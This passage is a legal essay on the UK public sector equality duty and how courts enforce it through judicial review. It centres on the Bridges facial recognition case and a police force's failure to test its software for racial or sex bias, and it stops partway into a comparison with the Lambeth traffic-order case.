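# Judicial Review of Equality Duties and Enforceable Pre-Deployment AI Assessment

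## The equality duty and how courts enforce it

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the *Equality Act 2010*, requires public bodies in Great Britain to consider how their work affects people of different race, sex, disability and other characteristics. Courts enforce it through judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached the duty by using live facial recognition without properly checking the system for bias. Some AI rules now require a similar assessment of a system's likely effects before anyone uses it on the public, but such a requirement does little if nobody can enforce it. The equality duty also requires public bodies to consider effects in advance, and claimants have litigated it for some twenty years, so its case law is a sensible place to look for what enforcement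 takes.

### Who owes the duty, and what it covers

Under section 149 a public authority must have "due regard" to the need to:

- eliminate discrimination, harassment, victimisation and any other conduct that the Act prohibits;
- advance equality of opportunity between those who have a particular protected characteristic and everyone else;
- foster good relations between those same groups.

Due regard means rigorous, open-minded consideration in proportion to what is at stake. According to the UK government's guidance for public authorities, *Public Sector Equality Duty* (2023), an official reforming a personal tax or benefit will probably have to consider the three aims in some depth, while one buying office equipment can be brief and think mainly about disabled users.

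Eight characteristics are relevant: race, sex, sexual orientation, disability, age, religion or belief, gender reassignment, and pregnancy and maternity. Marriage and civil partnership counts for the first aim only. Legal Island notes in *R (Good Law Project) v Commission for Equality and Human Rights* (2026) that the Supreme Court held in an earlier case that "sex" in the Act refers to biological sex.

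Schedule 19 of the Act lists almost 200 authorities and categories of authority that owe the duty, among them police forces, local councils and state schools. For most of them, the duty covers everything they do, including how they manage their own staff. A private company owes the duty only while it exercises a public function, such as running a prison. When a company merely sells software to a police force, the force owes the duty, because policing is the force's function. The Act makes exceptions for Parliament, judicial functions and parts of immigration work. Northern Ireland has its own, older provision.

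### A duty beside the bans

Much of the rest of the Act consists of prohibitions. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination is applying a rule or practice that is neutral on its face but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and cannot be justified as a proportionate way of reaching a legitimate aim. Section 29 forbids a service provider to discriminate in the terms of a service, by ending the service, or by subjecting someone to any other detriment (Salmon and O'Leary, *Discrimination*, 2026).

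Suppose a council moves its housing applications online and closes the counter. Everyone sees the same form, but older people may lose out because fewer of them go online. If they do, and the council cannot justify the change, it has discriminated indirectly. A claimant must prove the disadvantage to win on that ground. The equality duty requires the council to consider how the change will affect older residents before it closes the counter. The council can breach the duty by failing to do so, even if those residents later manage well. The official Explanatory Notes to the *Equality Act 2010* include internet-only council services among their examples of what the duty could lead a council to review.

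In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal made the same distinction between the "positive" duty and the "negative" ones. The judges said the positive duty is meant to stop an authority from inadvertently overlooking information it should take into account.

Claimants often plead indirect discrimination and breach of the equality duty as separate grounds. In *R (YVR) v Birmingham City Council* (2025), a severely disabled man who could never work challenged his council's care charges on both grounds, but only the equality duty was in issue in the Court of Appeal. A statistical disparity does not automatically establish either claim. Cornerstone Barristers, in *Court of Appeal upholds legality of homelessness database* (2025), describe a challenge to the system that Tower Hamlets, a London borough, used to log homeless applicants who needed a move to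 suitable accommodation. More women than men were on the database, but the court held that this alone amounted to neither indirect discrimination nor a breach of the duty.

### From the Stephen Lawrence Inquiry to section 149

Legal duties to consider equality predate the Act. Section 71 of the Race Relations Act 1976 required local authorities, but no other bodies, to make arrangements with a view to carrying out their functions with due regard to eliminating racial discrimination. McColgan (2015), in *Litigating the Public Sector Equality Duty*, finds no decision in which the original section supported a judicial review against a public authority.

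Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, died in a racist attack in London in 1993. The public inquiry into the police's handling of the case reported in 1999 and found "institutional racism". Parliament responded with the Race Relations (Amendment) Act 2000, which rewrote section 71 and extended it to a long list of public bodies. The discrimination lawyer Karon Monaghan, whom the judges in Bridges quoted at length, describes the change as a move away from a scheme in which only proven wrongdoers were liable. Under the new law, authorities were expected to examine their own practices before anyone had proved a wrong.

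Many local authorities were slow to act on the duty. A formal investigation by the Commission for Racial Equality found that only 42.4% of them had carried out any race equality impact assessment in the four years to 2006. One solicitor recalled that many discrimination lawyers thought the duty a white elephant.

McColgan dates the change to a judgment of July 2005. The Ministry of Defence had set up a compensation scheme for people the Japanese had held prisoner in the Second World War, but excluded British subjects unless they, a parent or a grandparent had been born in the UK. This rule excluded Diana Elias. The High Court held that the scheme discriminated indirectly on grounds of race, and that the ministry had breached section 71 by not considering the discrimination in advance. Because the ministry had not noticed that its rule could discriminate, it found the rule harder to justify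 afterwards.

Parallel duties followed for disability in December 2006 and for sex in April 2007. The Equality Act merged the three into one and added age, religion or belief and sexual orientation, with effect from 5 April 2011. Governments have been ambivalent about the merged duty. An independent review for ministers in 2013 warned public bodies not to "gold plate" their compliance, and the 2023 guidance repeats the warning.

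### Judicial review in plain terms

Judicial review is a procedure in which someone asks a court to examine whether a public body has acted lawfully. In England and Wales a claim normally starts in the Administrative Court, part of the High Court, and may go on to the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court. Formally, the Crown brings the claim on the application of the person concerned, which is why cases have names like *R (Bridges)*, where R stands for Rex or Regina.

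Courts review whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its decision was a good one. Mrs Justice Andrews stressed this in *R (Aspinall) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2014), a High Court case about support for severely disabled people. A body acts unlawfully if, for example, it misreads its powers, follows an unfair procedure, fails to consider something the law requires it to consider, or reaches a conclusion that no reasonable body could reach. Lawyers call the last of these *Wednesbury* unreasonableness, after a 1940s case. The equality duty is one of the things a body must consider, so a court can find even a sensible decision unlawful if the body neglected the duty in reaching it.

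Under section 156 of the Act, a breach of the duty gives no private right to sue. If a claimant wins on judicial review, the court may set the decision aside or simply declare it unlawful.

### What counts as due regard

Section 149 is short, and judges have supplied most of its working content. The usual starting point is the High Court's *R (Brown) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2008). The government had proposed closing up to 2,500 post offices. Judy Brown, a disabled pensioner in Hastings who could not stand or walk for long without pain, used her local branch twice a week, for her own banking and for that of her 86-year-old mother. She argued that ministers had neglected the disability duty then in force. She lost. But the two judges distilled six principles from earlier cases, "tentatively" as they put it, and courts have repeated them ever since:

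- The people who take the decision must know about the duty. An incomplete or mistaken grasp of it means that they have not had due regard.
- They must fulfil it before and at the time they consider the policy, as a conscious exercise. Justifying the decision afterwards does not count.
- They must exercise it in substance, with rigour and with an open mind. Ticking boxes is not enough.
- They cannot delegate it. Others may do the practical work, but only if they are able and willing to have due regard themselves, and the authority has to supervise them properly.
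- The duty is a continuing one.
- It is good practice to keep records, since an authority without them may struggle to persuade a court that it gave the matter any thought.

Courts have applied the timing rule against authorities that planned to assess a policy's effects after adopting it. In 2008 Ealing, another London borough, decided to replace its dedicated funding for Southall Black Sisters, a group that helped women experiencing domestic violence, with money for a single provider serving everyone. It planned to assess the effect on minority ethnic women afterwards. The High Court held that a council could not lawfully adopt a policy contingent on a later assessment. By the same reasoning, a public body that switches on a system before commissioning a bias test is open to legal challenge.

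An authority can meet the duty in substance without naming section 149, so long as it really considered what the section covers, but a bare mention of the law is not enough. When Harrow council rationed adult care in 2007, the papers before councillors referred to a potential conflict with the disability legislation. The judge found that this would not give a busy councillor any idea of the duties the legislation imposed.

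The fifth principle, that the duty is a continuing one, does not by itself require an authority to monitor its policies constantly. The High Court found Enfield council in breach for failing to monitor its housing statistics, but the Court of Appeal reversed that finding in November 2025. According to the Solicitors Journal's *RR v London Borough of Enfield*, the Court of Appeal ruled that section 149 applies when a body exercises a specific function and contains no freestanding obligation to monitor.

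Judges now tend to cite the longer summary that Lord Justice McCombe gave in *Bracking* (2013). The case concerned the Independent Living Fund, which helped severely disabled people pay for personal assistants so that they could live at home, work or study. It had about 18,000 users by the time of the later litigation. In December 2012 the Minister for Disabled People decided to close the fund. The Court of Appeal quashed her decision because no evidence showed that anyone had drawn her attention to her specific obligations under section 149, rather than to equality in general. Two of the three judges also held that her officials' papers had not conveyed how gravely the closure might affect users. The third, Lord Justice Elias, thought there was "just sufficient" evidence that she understood this, because she knew what the fund was for and had met many of the people affected.

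Under McCombe's summary, which the High Court set out again in *Aspinall*, the duty is personal to the decision-maker. Only what the minister knew and weighed counts, not what her officials knew but didn't tell her. Officials must be rigorous in making inquiries and reporting the results, and must not simply tell a minister what they think she wants to hear. McCombe also described a "heavy burden" on public authorities to have evidence that they had discharged the duty. Although the claimant brings the case, in practice an authority without such evidence is likely to lose.

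The duty of inquiry matters especially for new technology, where the relevant facts may not be known until someone looks for them. If an authority lacks the material it needs to make a lawful decision, it must obtain that material, and often must consult the groups concerned. This duty combines section 149 with a general rule of public law. The House of Lords held in a 1970s case about schools in Tameside that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. How far those steps must go depends on the context, and the Court of Appeal said in *Bridges* that the duty "does not require the impossible".

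Once a court is satisfied that the authority properly appreciated the impact on equality, the authority decides how much weight to give that impact, and it may decide that saving money matters more. The minister's successor decided in March 2014 to close the Independent Living Fund after all.

A public body can comply with the equality duty and still make a harmful decision. The judges in *Bridges* accepted that the duty concerns process and not outcome, but gave reasons for valuing it. Good processes tend to produce better-informed decisions, make authorities accountable whatever the outcome, and reassure the public that officials have considered everyone's interests. Other judges have defended the limit itself. In a 2013 case about cuts to housing benefit, Lord Justice Laws argued that elected government should resolve political controversies and that judicial restraint keeps the duty in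 its proper place. Both arguments have merit, but under either one the most a claimant can win is a properly made decision.

### The status of an equality impact assessment

Most authorities record their thinking in an equality impact assessment (EIA). English law does not require one, though many officials believe it does. In *Brown*, the claimant complained that the government had not carried out a disability impact assessment of the closures. The High Court held that the duty went no further than considering whether to carry one out, along with other means of gathering information. An authority's decision not to do an assessment could be challenged only if it was unreasonable, irrational or disproportionate. The judges also corrected a department's staff manual and a statutory code of practice, both of which had presented the assessment as compulsory.

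Courts treat an EIA as evidence, and have said that it is not a legal document and that they do not judge the quality of its drafting. A thin or missing EIA need not be fatal if other papers show that the decision-maker had the necessary information. Flaws in an EIA matter more when the decision-maker had nothing else. McColgan points to 2011 judgments against Birmingham and the Isle of Wight over restrictions on adult care, where flaws in the EIAs proved critical because the councillors had relied on the information in them. The barristers' chambers 11KBW notes that an authority's failure, without good reason, to follow guidance from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the equality regulator for Great Britain, can also be evidence of breach. An authority in England does not normally have to publish an EIA, but a claimant may obtain it in litigation or through a freedom of information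 request.

Scotland and Wales have gone further than England in requiring authorities to assess their policies. Section 153 lets ministers in London, Cardiff and Edinburgh each impose specific duties in support of the general one. English bodies must publish equality objectives and annual information about their compliance, but have no express obligation to assess each policy. The Scottish regulations of 2012 require a listed authority to assess a proposed new or revised policy against the three aims, to the extent necessary to fulfil the duty, and to publish the results if it goes ahead. The Welsh regulations of 2011 require authorities to make arrangements for assessing the likely impact of proposed policies. A Scottish or Welsh claimant can therefore complain that an assessment is missing, while an English claimant has to argue that the authority did not do the thinking the general duty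 requires.

### How live facial recognition works

The technology at issue in *Bridges* compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, a set of images of people the police are looking for. According to the Court of Appeal, the software first converts each watchlist image into numbers that represent the facial features. It then detects each face in live camera footage of a street or entrance, extracts the same kind of numbers and compares them with every entry on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software raises an alert if the score reaches a set threshold. The manufacturer usually suggests a threshold, but most systems let the user change it.

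South Wales Police used software called NeoFace Watch on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019, with watchlists of 400 to 800 people drawn mainly from custody photographs. The software could scan 50 faces a second, and it may have scanned around 500,000 during the 2017 and 2018 deployments, nearly all of them the faces of people of no interest to the police. When it raised an alert, an officer compared the two images, and nearby colleagues could approach the person only if the officer believed the images matched. On 21 December 2017, the system produced ten possible matches in a Cardiff shopping street. Eight were correct, and the police made two arrests.

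The software can wrongly flag someone who is not on the watchlist or miss someone who is. The false positive identification rate is the share of scanned people not on the watchlist who trigger an alert. The true positive identification rate is the share of scanned people on the watchlist who trigger one, and the software misses the rest. Lowering the threshold catches more people on the watchlist but also wrongly flags more people who are not on it.

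Neither rate is the proportion of alerts that are wrong, though both are easily confused with it. The court described the "false alarm rate" as the percentage of incorrect matches, without specifying a percentage of what. Suppose 10,000 people pass a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. With a false positive identification rate of 0.1%, about ten of the other 9,990 people trigger an alert. With a true positive identification rate of 80%, eight of the ten people on the watchlist also trigger one. More than half of the 18 alerts are then wrong, even though the system has wrongly flagged only about one in a thousand people who are not on the watchlist.

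Both rates can differ between groups. If the false positive identification rate is 0.1% for white passers-by and 0.3% for Black passers-by, an innocent Black person is three times as likely to set off an alert, and an officer then has to decide whether to stop them. Raising the threshold would reduce false alerts for everyone, but the system would miss more wanted people, and the gap between groups might not close.

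## Why the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police

Neither South Wales Police nor anyone else in the case, except perhaps the manufacturer, knew whether the force's software had a gap of this kind between groups. The equality part of *Bridges* depended on whether the force could lawfully remain ignorant of this. In the High Court's *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019), two judges held that it could, because nothing had given it a specific reason to suspect the software. A year later, three Court of Appeal judges unanimously disagreed.

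### The trial and the "Initial Assessment"

South Wales Police first sought funding for a trial of live facial recognition in January 2017. By April it had the funding and an agreement with NEC, the maker of NeoFace Watch, and in early June it used the technology at the Champions League final in Cardiff. The force was the national lead on the technology, so its trial was also a test for other forces.

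On 13 April 2017 the force completed an equality impact assessment headed "Initial Assessment". This account of it comes from one side, Bridges's lawyers, who describe and quote the document in their written outline of the appeal (Squires, Wills and Goulding's *Appellant's Replacement Skeleton Argument* (2020)). The form asked whether the system "could have a differential impact" on people of different races or sexes. The force answered that it could not, because the software "does not define race", and gave the same answer for sex. It concluded that it did not need a full assessment.

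The force's answer addresses whether the software sorts people by race, but not whether it makes more mistakes about people of some races than others. A program that doesn't sort people by race can still do that, for instance if its developers trained it on too few Black faces. The lawyers argued that the force had considered direct discrimination but overlooked indirect discrimination.

The two courts read the word "Initial" differently. The High Court took it to mean that the force had sensibly considered equality early and left room for further evaluation as the project developed. The Court of Appeal thought it meant only that a first look had raised no concerns that seemed to need investigating. The second reading fits later events better, since the force never wrote another equality impact assessment. By April 2020, according to the *Appellant's Replacement Skeleton Argument*, it had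 deployed the system 70 times and scanned as many as 26,174 faces in a single deployment.

### Edward Bridges and the two deployments

Edward Bridges is a civil liberties campaigner who lives in Cardiff. Liberty, a membership organisation that campaigns on civil liberties, supported his claim.

On 21 December 2017 he was in Queen Street, a busy shopping area, and came within about six to ten feet of a police van fitted with cameras. He said he saw no signs and had no other warning until he was close to the van. The force was using three watchlists that day. One held a single person suspected of a serious crime, another held 382 people wanted on warrants, and the third held 536 suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime in its area.

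The second occasion was 27 March 2018, when Bridges joined a protest outside an arms fair at the Motorpoint Arena. The force had pointed its cameras at the entrance because people involved in earlier protests there had caused criminal damage and made two hoax bomb calls. The system raised one alert, correctly identifying a woman with a conviction for a false bomb report at the previous year's event. Officers told the commander that she was there but took no other action. Bridges told the court that he found the use of the cameras at a protest "particularly distressing".

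South Wales Police could not check whether it had scanned Bridges on either day, because the system immediately deletes the faces of people who match nobody on the watchlist. For pragmatic reasons, the force accepted that it had captured his image both times. He had never been on a watchlist, and no officer spoke to him. His equality complaint was that the force had used the system on crowds without finding out whether it treated people equally, so the claim did not depend on anything the police had done to him personally.

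He filed the claim in October 2018. Both sides treated it as a test case, agreed not to seek costs from each other, and wanted the courts' guidance before police forces adopted the technology nationally. Counsel told the High Court that no court in the world had considered the technology before. The High Court dismissed the whole claim on 4 September 2019. The Court of Appeal heard the case in June 2020 and gave judgment on 11 August.

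### The five grounds of appeal

Bridges appealed on five grounds and won on three of them:

1. **Lawful basis under Article 8.** Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and a state may interfere with it only "in accordance with the law". He won. The rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to set up the cameras.
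2. **Proportionality under Article 8.** He argued that the High Court should have counted the intrusion on everyone the force scanned, and not just on him. He lost.
3. **The data protection impact assessment (DPIA)**, which must address the risks that processing personal data poses to people's rights. He won, as a consequence of the first ground, because the force had written its DPIA on the footing that it was not infringing Article 8.
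4. **The policy document on sensitive data.** He argued that the High Court should have decided whether the force's document was adequate. He lost.
5. **The equality duty.** He won.

Thomas Yarrow, a barrister who had acted for the Home Secretary in the appeal, called the result a narrow and somewhat Pyrrhic victory in Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020). He listed six points on which the police had prevailed, all concerning Article 8. For example, the judges refused to consider how the police might use the technology in future, and they accepted that a force's own policy documents could form part of the relevant "law". He reported the equality duty finding separately and did not try to narrow it.

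Hugh Tomlinson, a barrister from the same chambers as Bridges's counsel, was more enthusiastic. On the legal blog Inforrm, he called the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology, but expected a long struggle to follow.

The equality ground did not depend on the others. A force could address the first ground by writing stricter rules about watchlists and locations and still not know whether the software misidentified women or Black people more often.

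The second and fifth grounds also show that privacy law and the equality duty treat small effects on many people differently. On proportionality, the judges agreed with the police that the intrusion on each passer-by was negligible, and said that adding up negligible intrusions was "not a question of simple multiplication". The equality duty concerns groups, so a small risk to each person can matter if it falls more heavily on one group than another. An authority cannot find that out by looking at one claimant.

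### Why the High Court found no breach

Bridges's expert was Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University. Jain explained that the accuracy of a facial recognition system depends considerably on the images its developers use to train it, and that bias was a feature of common systems. He could not say whether NeoFace Watch was biased, because he had no access to its training data. He said the force could not judge either, for the same reason.

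The High Court found "an air of unreality" about the complaint. The judges said that when the force began its trial of the software in April 2017, it had no specific reason to assume that the software might be more reliable for men than for women, or for white people than for others. They saw no firm evidence of this even at the hearing two years later. Jain had said that without knowing the training data, the force would find it difficult to confirm whether the system was biased. The judges replied that the opposite was also true. They treated the lack of information as favouring neither side, and a claimant who cannot show a problem ordinarily loses.

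They therefore dismissed as "mere speculation" the argument that the force should have gathered information on possible disparities. They suggested that the force might now wish to consider whether to investigate, and that in deciding it could take into account that an officer checked every alert. But in their view, the fact that the force might do more in future did not show that it had breached the duty so far.

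It is often reasonable not to look for a problem that nobody suspects, because public bodies buy many products and any of them might in theory work less well for some group. If officials must investigate when they have a specific reason for concern, they know when to act and the burden stays manageable.

The High Court's approach fits badly with the facts, though. Bridges's lawyers said that journalists, campaign groups and academics had reported for some years before the trial that facial recognition could be less accurate for women and for Black people. The court also quoted Jain's remark about common systems. It rejected the claim because it had no evidence about this particular product, even though it had evidence about the technology in general.

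### Why proof of bias could not come first

The Court of Appeal thought the claim raised "a serious issue of public concern", which the force ought to have considered properly. The judges accepted that there was no evidence that this software was biased, but said that resting the decision on that "put the cart before the horse", because the force first had to consider the risk of bias.

An authority usually learns whether a tool treats groups differently by investigating it. If the duty to investigate arose only after someone else had produced evidence of a difference, it would apply only when that person had already done much of the investigation. The duty would then do little to serve its purpose of preventing oversights.

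Only the manufacturer or the force could readily have tested the software for bias, because the manufacturer would not release its training data and the force deleted the faces of people who set off no alert. A claimant required to prove bias would have needed evidence that was hard to get. That requirement would also have made an authority that chose not to test its software safer in court than one that tested it and found a problem.

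Requiring proof of bias first would also have made the equality duty harder to distinguish from the ban on indirect discrimination. A claimant who could show that the software wrongly flagged Black people more often would already have much of the evidence for a discrimination claim, and so would have less need of the equality duty. The judges stressed that Bridges had not claimed discrimination, only that the force had failed to consider the risk of it.

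The two courts did not openly disagree about the general principles. The Court of Appeal noted that the lower court had cited no case law on the duty, perhaps because nobody disputed it. It took its principles from *Bracking*, including that an authority must acquire any relevant material it lacks.

The court relied on evidence, particularly Jain's, that facial recognition programs can sometimes be biased, and did not hold that the mere possibility of bias always calls for an investigation. It also gave weight to public concern about relations between the police and minority ethnic communities, which the judges said had not diminished since the Stephen Lawrence report of 1999. The equality duty mattered because a policy that looks neutral to the authority adopting it may affect some people much more than others. The force's assessment of April 2017 illustrates this, since its author apparently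 took the software's blindness to race as proof that it could not affect races differently.

So evidence about a type of technology can be enough to oblige an authority to ask about the particular product it is using. Megan Goulding, the Liberty lawyer who worked on the appeal, told practitioners in a talk that her first lesson from the judgment is that public authorities cannot rely on a lack of evidence to discharge the duty (Goulding, 2021, *Bridges v South Wales Police*). That is right where, as here, they had reason to look for the evidence and did not, but it would be too broad where nothing pointed to a possible problem.

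### Why the force's defences failed

Officers checked every alert before approaching anyone, and the High Court had given this particular weight. It called the check an important failsafe and criticised Jain for not saying how far the check could make up for any bias in the software.

The Court of Appeal gave three reasons why the "human failsafe" did not discharge the duty. First, the duty concerns process, not outcome, so the failsafe was irrelevant in principle. Second, humans also make mistakes, especially in identifying people. The judges mentioned the warnings that juries in criminal trials must hear about identification evidence, particularly where a witness had never seen the person before. An officer comparing a passer-by with a custody photograph will often not have seen the person before either. Third, the failsafe did not address Bridges's complaint that the force had not obtained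 information about possible bias.

The first reason may be too broad if read on its own. An authority that had measured a difference between groups could surely consider, when deciding what to do, how many of the resulting errors its officers would catch. The third reason is more persuasive and suggests a narrower rule, that an authority cannot rely on a safeguard instead of finding out what it has to guard against.

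A calculation shows why the force needed both. Suppose 10,000 white and 10,000 Black people walk past a camera and none of them is on the watchlist. With the false positive identification rates used earlier, 0.1% and 0.3%, the software wrongly flags 10 white people and 30 Black people. If officers then reject nine out of ten false alerts for each group, they wrongly approach one white person and three Black people. The check greatly reduces the number of errors, but an innocent Black person is still three times as likely to be approached as an innocent white person. If officers are also worse at recognising Black faces, the gap widens.

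The check was not perfect in Cardiff either. Officers did not intervene over one of the two false matches in Queen Street, which implies that they did over the other. The High Court pointed out that nobody was wrongly arrested, but an officer had apparently compared the two faces and agreed with the software.

The force also argued that it had kept the system under review during the trial. Its evidence came mainly from Dominic Edgell, a constable in its digital services division, who had checked the alerts from deployments up to June 2018 and seen no sign of bias. The High Court accepted that the force was continuing to review events against the aims of section 149, and said this was what the duty required during a trial.

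The Court of Appeal held that this was wrong in law, because the duty is the same whether or not an authority calls its activity a trial. The judges said that, if anything, it is even more important to gather the relevant information before or during a trial.

That makes sense for two reasons. People hold trials to learn things, and a trial that cannot reveal differences between groups gives no warning before a wider launch. This trial also affected real people. The police scanned crowds for people wanted on warrants and made arrests, and a shopper whom the software wrongly flagged would have been no better off because it was a pilot.

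Other courts have said that what counts as due regard depends on the stage an authority has reached. Garden Court Chambers' training slides, *The Public Sector Equality Duty* (2021), quote a 2019 High Court judgment making this point, *Hollow v Surrey*, and Bridges's own lawyers accepted it. It is compatible with what the appeal judges said about trials. An authority that is still sketching out an idea may have little to examine. By December 2017, South Wales Police had bought a finished product and was scanning Christmas shoppers with it, so it was well past the early stage, whatever it called the project.

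The force's last two arguments relied on Edgell's statistics and the manufacturer's assurances about its training data. The statistics covered only people who had set off an alert, so they could not show whether the software was more likely to flag some groups wrongly. The assurances also failed because the manufacturer would not disclose the details needed to test them. The force had obtained them only in response to the litigation, and the judges noted that it had not sought them to fulfil the duty.

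### What the judges held and what they left open

The Court of Appeal's central finding was that the force had never tried to establish, either for itself or through an independent check, that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The force could not hand this task to the manufacturer, because the duty was its own. The court formally declared that the force had not complied with section 149 before or during the two deployments, or on an ongoing basis.

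Bridges's lawyers argued in writing that the reasoning in the April 2017 assessment was itself an error of law. At the hearing, his barrister, Dan Squires, did not formally abandon the argument, but he did not pursue it and said under questioning that he was concentrating on the continuing failure. The Court of Appeal therefore described the assessment without deciding whether it was a legal mistake to claim that software which "does not define race" cannot affect races differently. *Bridges* is strong authority on the failure to investigate, but weaker authority on how well a public body must reason in an equality impact assessment.

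The judges did not find that the software was biased. Nobody had alleged that it was, and the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) repeats that there was no clear evidence of bias. The judges declined to choose between Jain and the manufacturer's witness because settling a dispute between experts was not their role in a judicial review. They also did not rule out police use of live facial recognition. By the appeal, both sides agreed that the force had the power to use it, and Bridges's lawyers said expressly that police use could be lawful.

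The court also did not say what a proper test would involve, or how large a difference between groups would be too large. The judgment refers in one place to "unacceptable bias" and in another to "a racial or gender bias", so it is unclear whether a small measured difference would matter. Because the duty concerns process, a force that measured a difference, understood it and decided to carry on might still comply with section 149. It could then face a claim for indirect discrimination, with its own assessment as part of the claimant's evidence.

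The statement that the duty "does not require the impossible" only modestly limits what a claimant can demand, because an authority that cannot use one method still has to consider others. The judges accepted that the force could not know the race and sex of everyone who had walked past its cameras, because it deleted their data to protect their privacy. But they said that the software might still have a built-in bias, "which needs to be tested".

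Near the end of the judgment, the judges added that they "would hope" that all police forces intending to use the technology would wish to satisfy themselves that they had done everything reasonable to make sure it was free of racial or gender bias. This is advice, not an order, and other forces were not parties to the case. Disregarding the remark is not itself a breach, but a force that does so risks being sued under section 149 by someone who cites the court's earlier reasoning.

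### Whether "all that they reasonably could" sets a higher bar

On the equality ground, the judges concluded, in unusually demanding words, that South Wales Police had "not done all that they reasonably could to fulfil the PSED" (the public sector equality duty). Earlier in the judgment, they had described the duty as requiring reasonable steps to make inquiries.

A duty to take reasonable steps is less demanding than a duty to do all that one reasonably can. Suppose a force could reasonably ask the manufacturer for test results by race and sex, commission a test from an independent laboratory, or run its own test with volunteers. One good independent test might satisfy the first duty, but the second might require all three, and a claimant could then win by pointing to one the force had left out.

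The literal wording of the conclusion supports the stricter view. In that sentence the judges explain why the force lost, and they use similar words in the hope they express immediately afterwards. The setting also called for great care because the technology was new, the police were using it on very large numbers of people, and mistakes could lead to someone being stopped because of their race.

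The case for the ordinary standard is stronger. The judges gave no sign that they meant to change the law. They relied on *Bracking* as a well-known summary, and said that what the duty requires depends on the context. They also did not need a higher standard, because a force that had never tried to check the software for bias would fail either test. They expressed a "hope" that forces would do everything reasonable, but if the law already required this, they could have said so. The official summary of the judgment, which is not part of the court's reasons, describes the force's error as "not taking reasonable steps to make enquiries".

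A later Court of Appeal decision makes the stricter reading even harder to defend. In *Sheakh* (2022), the court rejected a challenge to three experimental traffic orders that Lambeth council in London had made for "low traffic neighbourhoods". According to 11KBW's *PSED ETOs*, the court said that section 149 implies a duty of reasonable inquiry but does not prescribe a particular procedure. A decision-maker must understand the obvious equality impacts of a policy before adopting it, and courts should not investigate an authority's assessment in an unduly legalistic way. Letting a claimant win by identifying one more reasonable step would invite something close to that kind of investigation.

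South Wales Police's defence that it was only running a trial fails despite *Sheakh*. Lambeth's orders were also experimental, but the council argued that it had already had regard to equality and would carry out further assessments. South Wales Police had decided in 2017 that it did not need a full assessment, and it still had not carried one out when the case reached the Court of Appeal.

The phrase is therefore better understood as a judgment on a force that had done almost nothing to find out whether its software was biased, when the circumstances called for a good deal of inquiry. If another force has commissioned a competent independent test and its decision-makers have understood the results, a claimant will probably have to show that the inquiry was inadequate, not merely that the force could have done more.

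## When a public body must investigate, and how far

An authority that inquires into equality can still lose in court if it inquires too late or leaves out something it needed to know. Section 149 requires due regard "in the exercise of its functions", so a judge has to work out which function the authority was exercising when it should have been thinking about equality. It might have been adopting a policy, trying one out, or applying an existing policy to one person. In the Court of Appeal's *RR, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Enfield* (2025), the appeal that Enfield council won over its housing statistics, Lord Justice Lewis said the starting point is to identify the function, and the next step is to ask whether the authority had due regard while exercising it.

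### Considering equality before deciding

In 2006 the Court of Appeal dismissed the Ministry of Defence's appeal in Diana Elias's case, which concerned the ministry's compensation scheme for wartime prisoners. Lady Justice Arden said the clear purpose of the old section 71 was to make public bodies consider race discrimination before making any policy decision that it might affect. She thought the ministry's failure to do this was very important.

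The ministry could have examined its birthplace rule while it was still designing the scheme, when the rule would have been easy to change. By the time it was defending the rule in court, it had announced the scheme and paid people under it. Officials in that position have a strong incentive to conclude that nothing is wrong. An authority that has signed a software contract and trained its staff has much the same incentive.

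But an authority cannot always finish its inquiries before it acts, because some effects of a policy appear only once it is in force.

### Gathering evidence in stages

Sofia Sheakh is severely disabled, cannot use public transport and depends on her car for every journey. In October 2020 a senior officer of Lambeth council approved three experimental traffic orders, which restricted motor traffic in parts of the borough to encourage walking and cycling. An experimental order lets a council try a measure for up to 18 months before deciding whether to make it permanent. Sheakh lived near one of the areas. She and others said that displaced traffic had congested the surrounding roads and lengthened their journeys, and that the council had overlooked this.

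When the officer approved the orders, the council had carried out a broad equality impact assessment of its transport strategy, but its assessments of the three areas were still drafts. It said it would complete them as evidence came in from the experiment.

Sheakh lost in both courts, though the judges gave narrow reasons. According to 11KBW, Mr Justice Kerr in the High Court treated the council's function as starting an experiment, not introducing the scheme permanently. Estates Gazette reports that he said a "rolling" assessment, which an authority fills in as it goes along, is easier to justify for an evolving function than for a one-off decision. He accepted one in Lambeth because the government had issued urgent guidance, public transport had almost come to a standstill, and the council needed to restrain traffic in residential areas. Without those unusual facts, according to Landmark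 Chambers' *High Court dismisses legal challenge to experimental traffic orders*, the officer's approach "might well not have passed" the due regard test.

The Court of Appeal agreed with him in 2022. Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Appeal rejects public sector equality duty challenge* reports that the judges thought one purpose of the experiment was to measure its effects on disabled people and other groups. Nobody could predict with confidence where the traffic would go. The officer's papers had set out the section 149 duty correctly, and his provisional view was that any harm would not be disproportionate to the benefits.

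The judges accepted that the council "did not grapple with" the point that disabled people who rely on cars would have longer journeys. This is the least convincing part of the decision. The court expected decision-makers to understand obvious equality impacts in advance, and it is fairly obvious that restricting traffic on some streets will lengthen some car journeys, and that people who cannot walk or cycle will have no alternative. The council could not have known how much longer the journeys would be, or for how many people, and perhaps the judges thought this was what mattered. The pandemic probably influenced the result a good deal. Local Government Lawyer reported that the Supreme Court later refused Sheakh permission to appeal, so the decision stands.

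The law leaves a little room for an authority to gather evidence in stages. The authority's case is strongest when only a trial can provide the missing information, the trial will record that information, and the authority will still have a real decision to make afterwards. The decision-maker must also consider section 149 before the trial starts, and know enough by then to form at least a provisional view of the likely harm. Urgency helps, but the Court of Appeal said that urgency alone, "even the urgency of a pandemic", does not excuse a failure to comply. Having already planned the later stages is not necessarily enough either.

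### Why a police trial was different

South Wales Police also said it was running a trial, but the Court of Appeal held that this made no difference to the duty. The two decisions are compatible, mainly because the authorities lacked different kinds of information.

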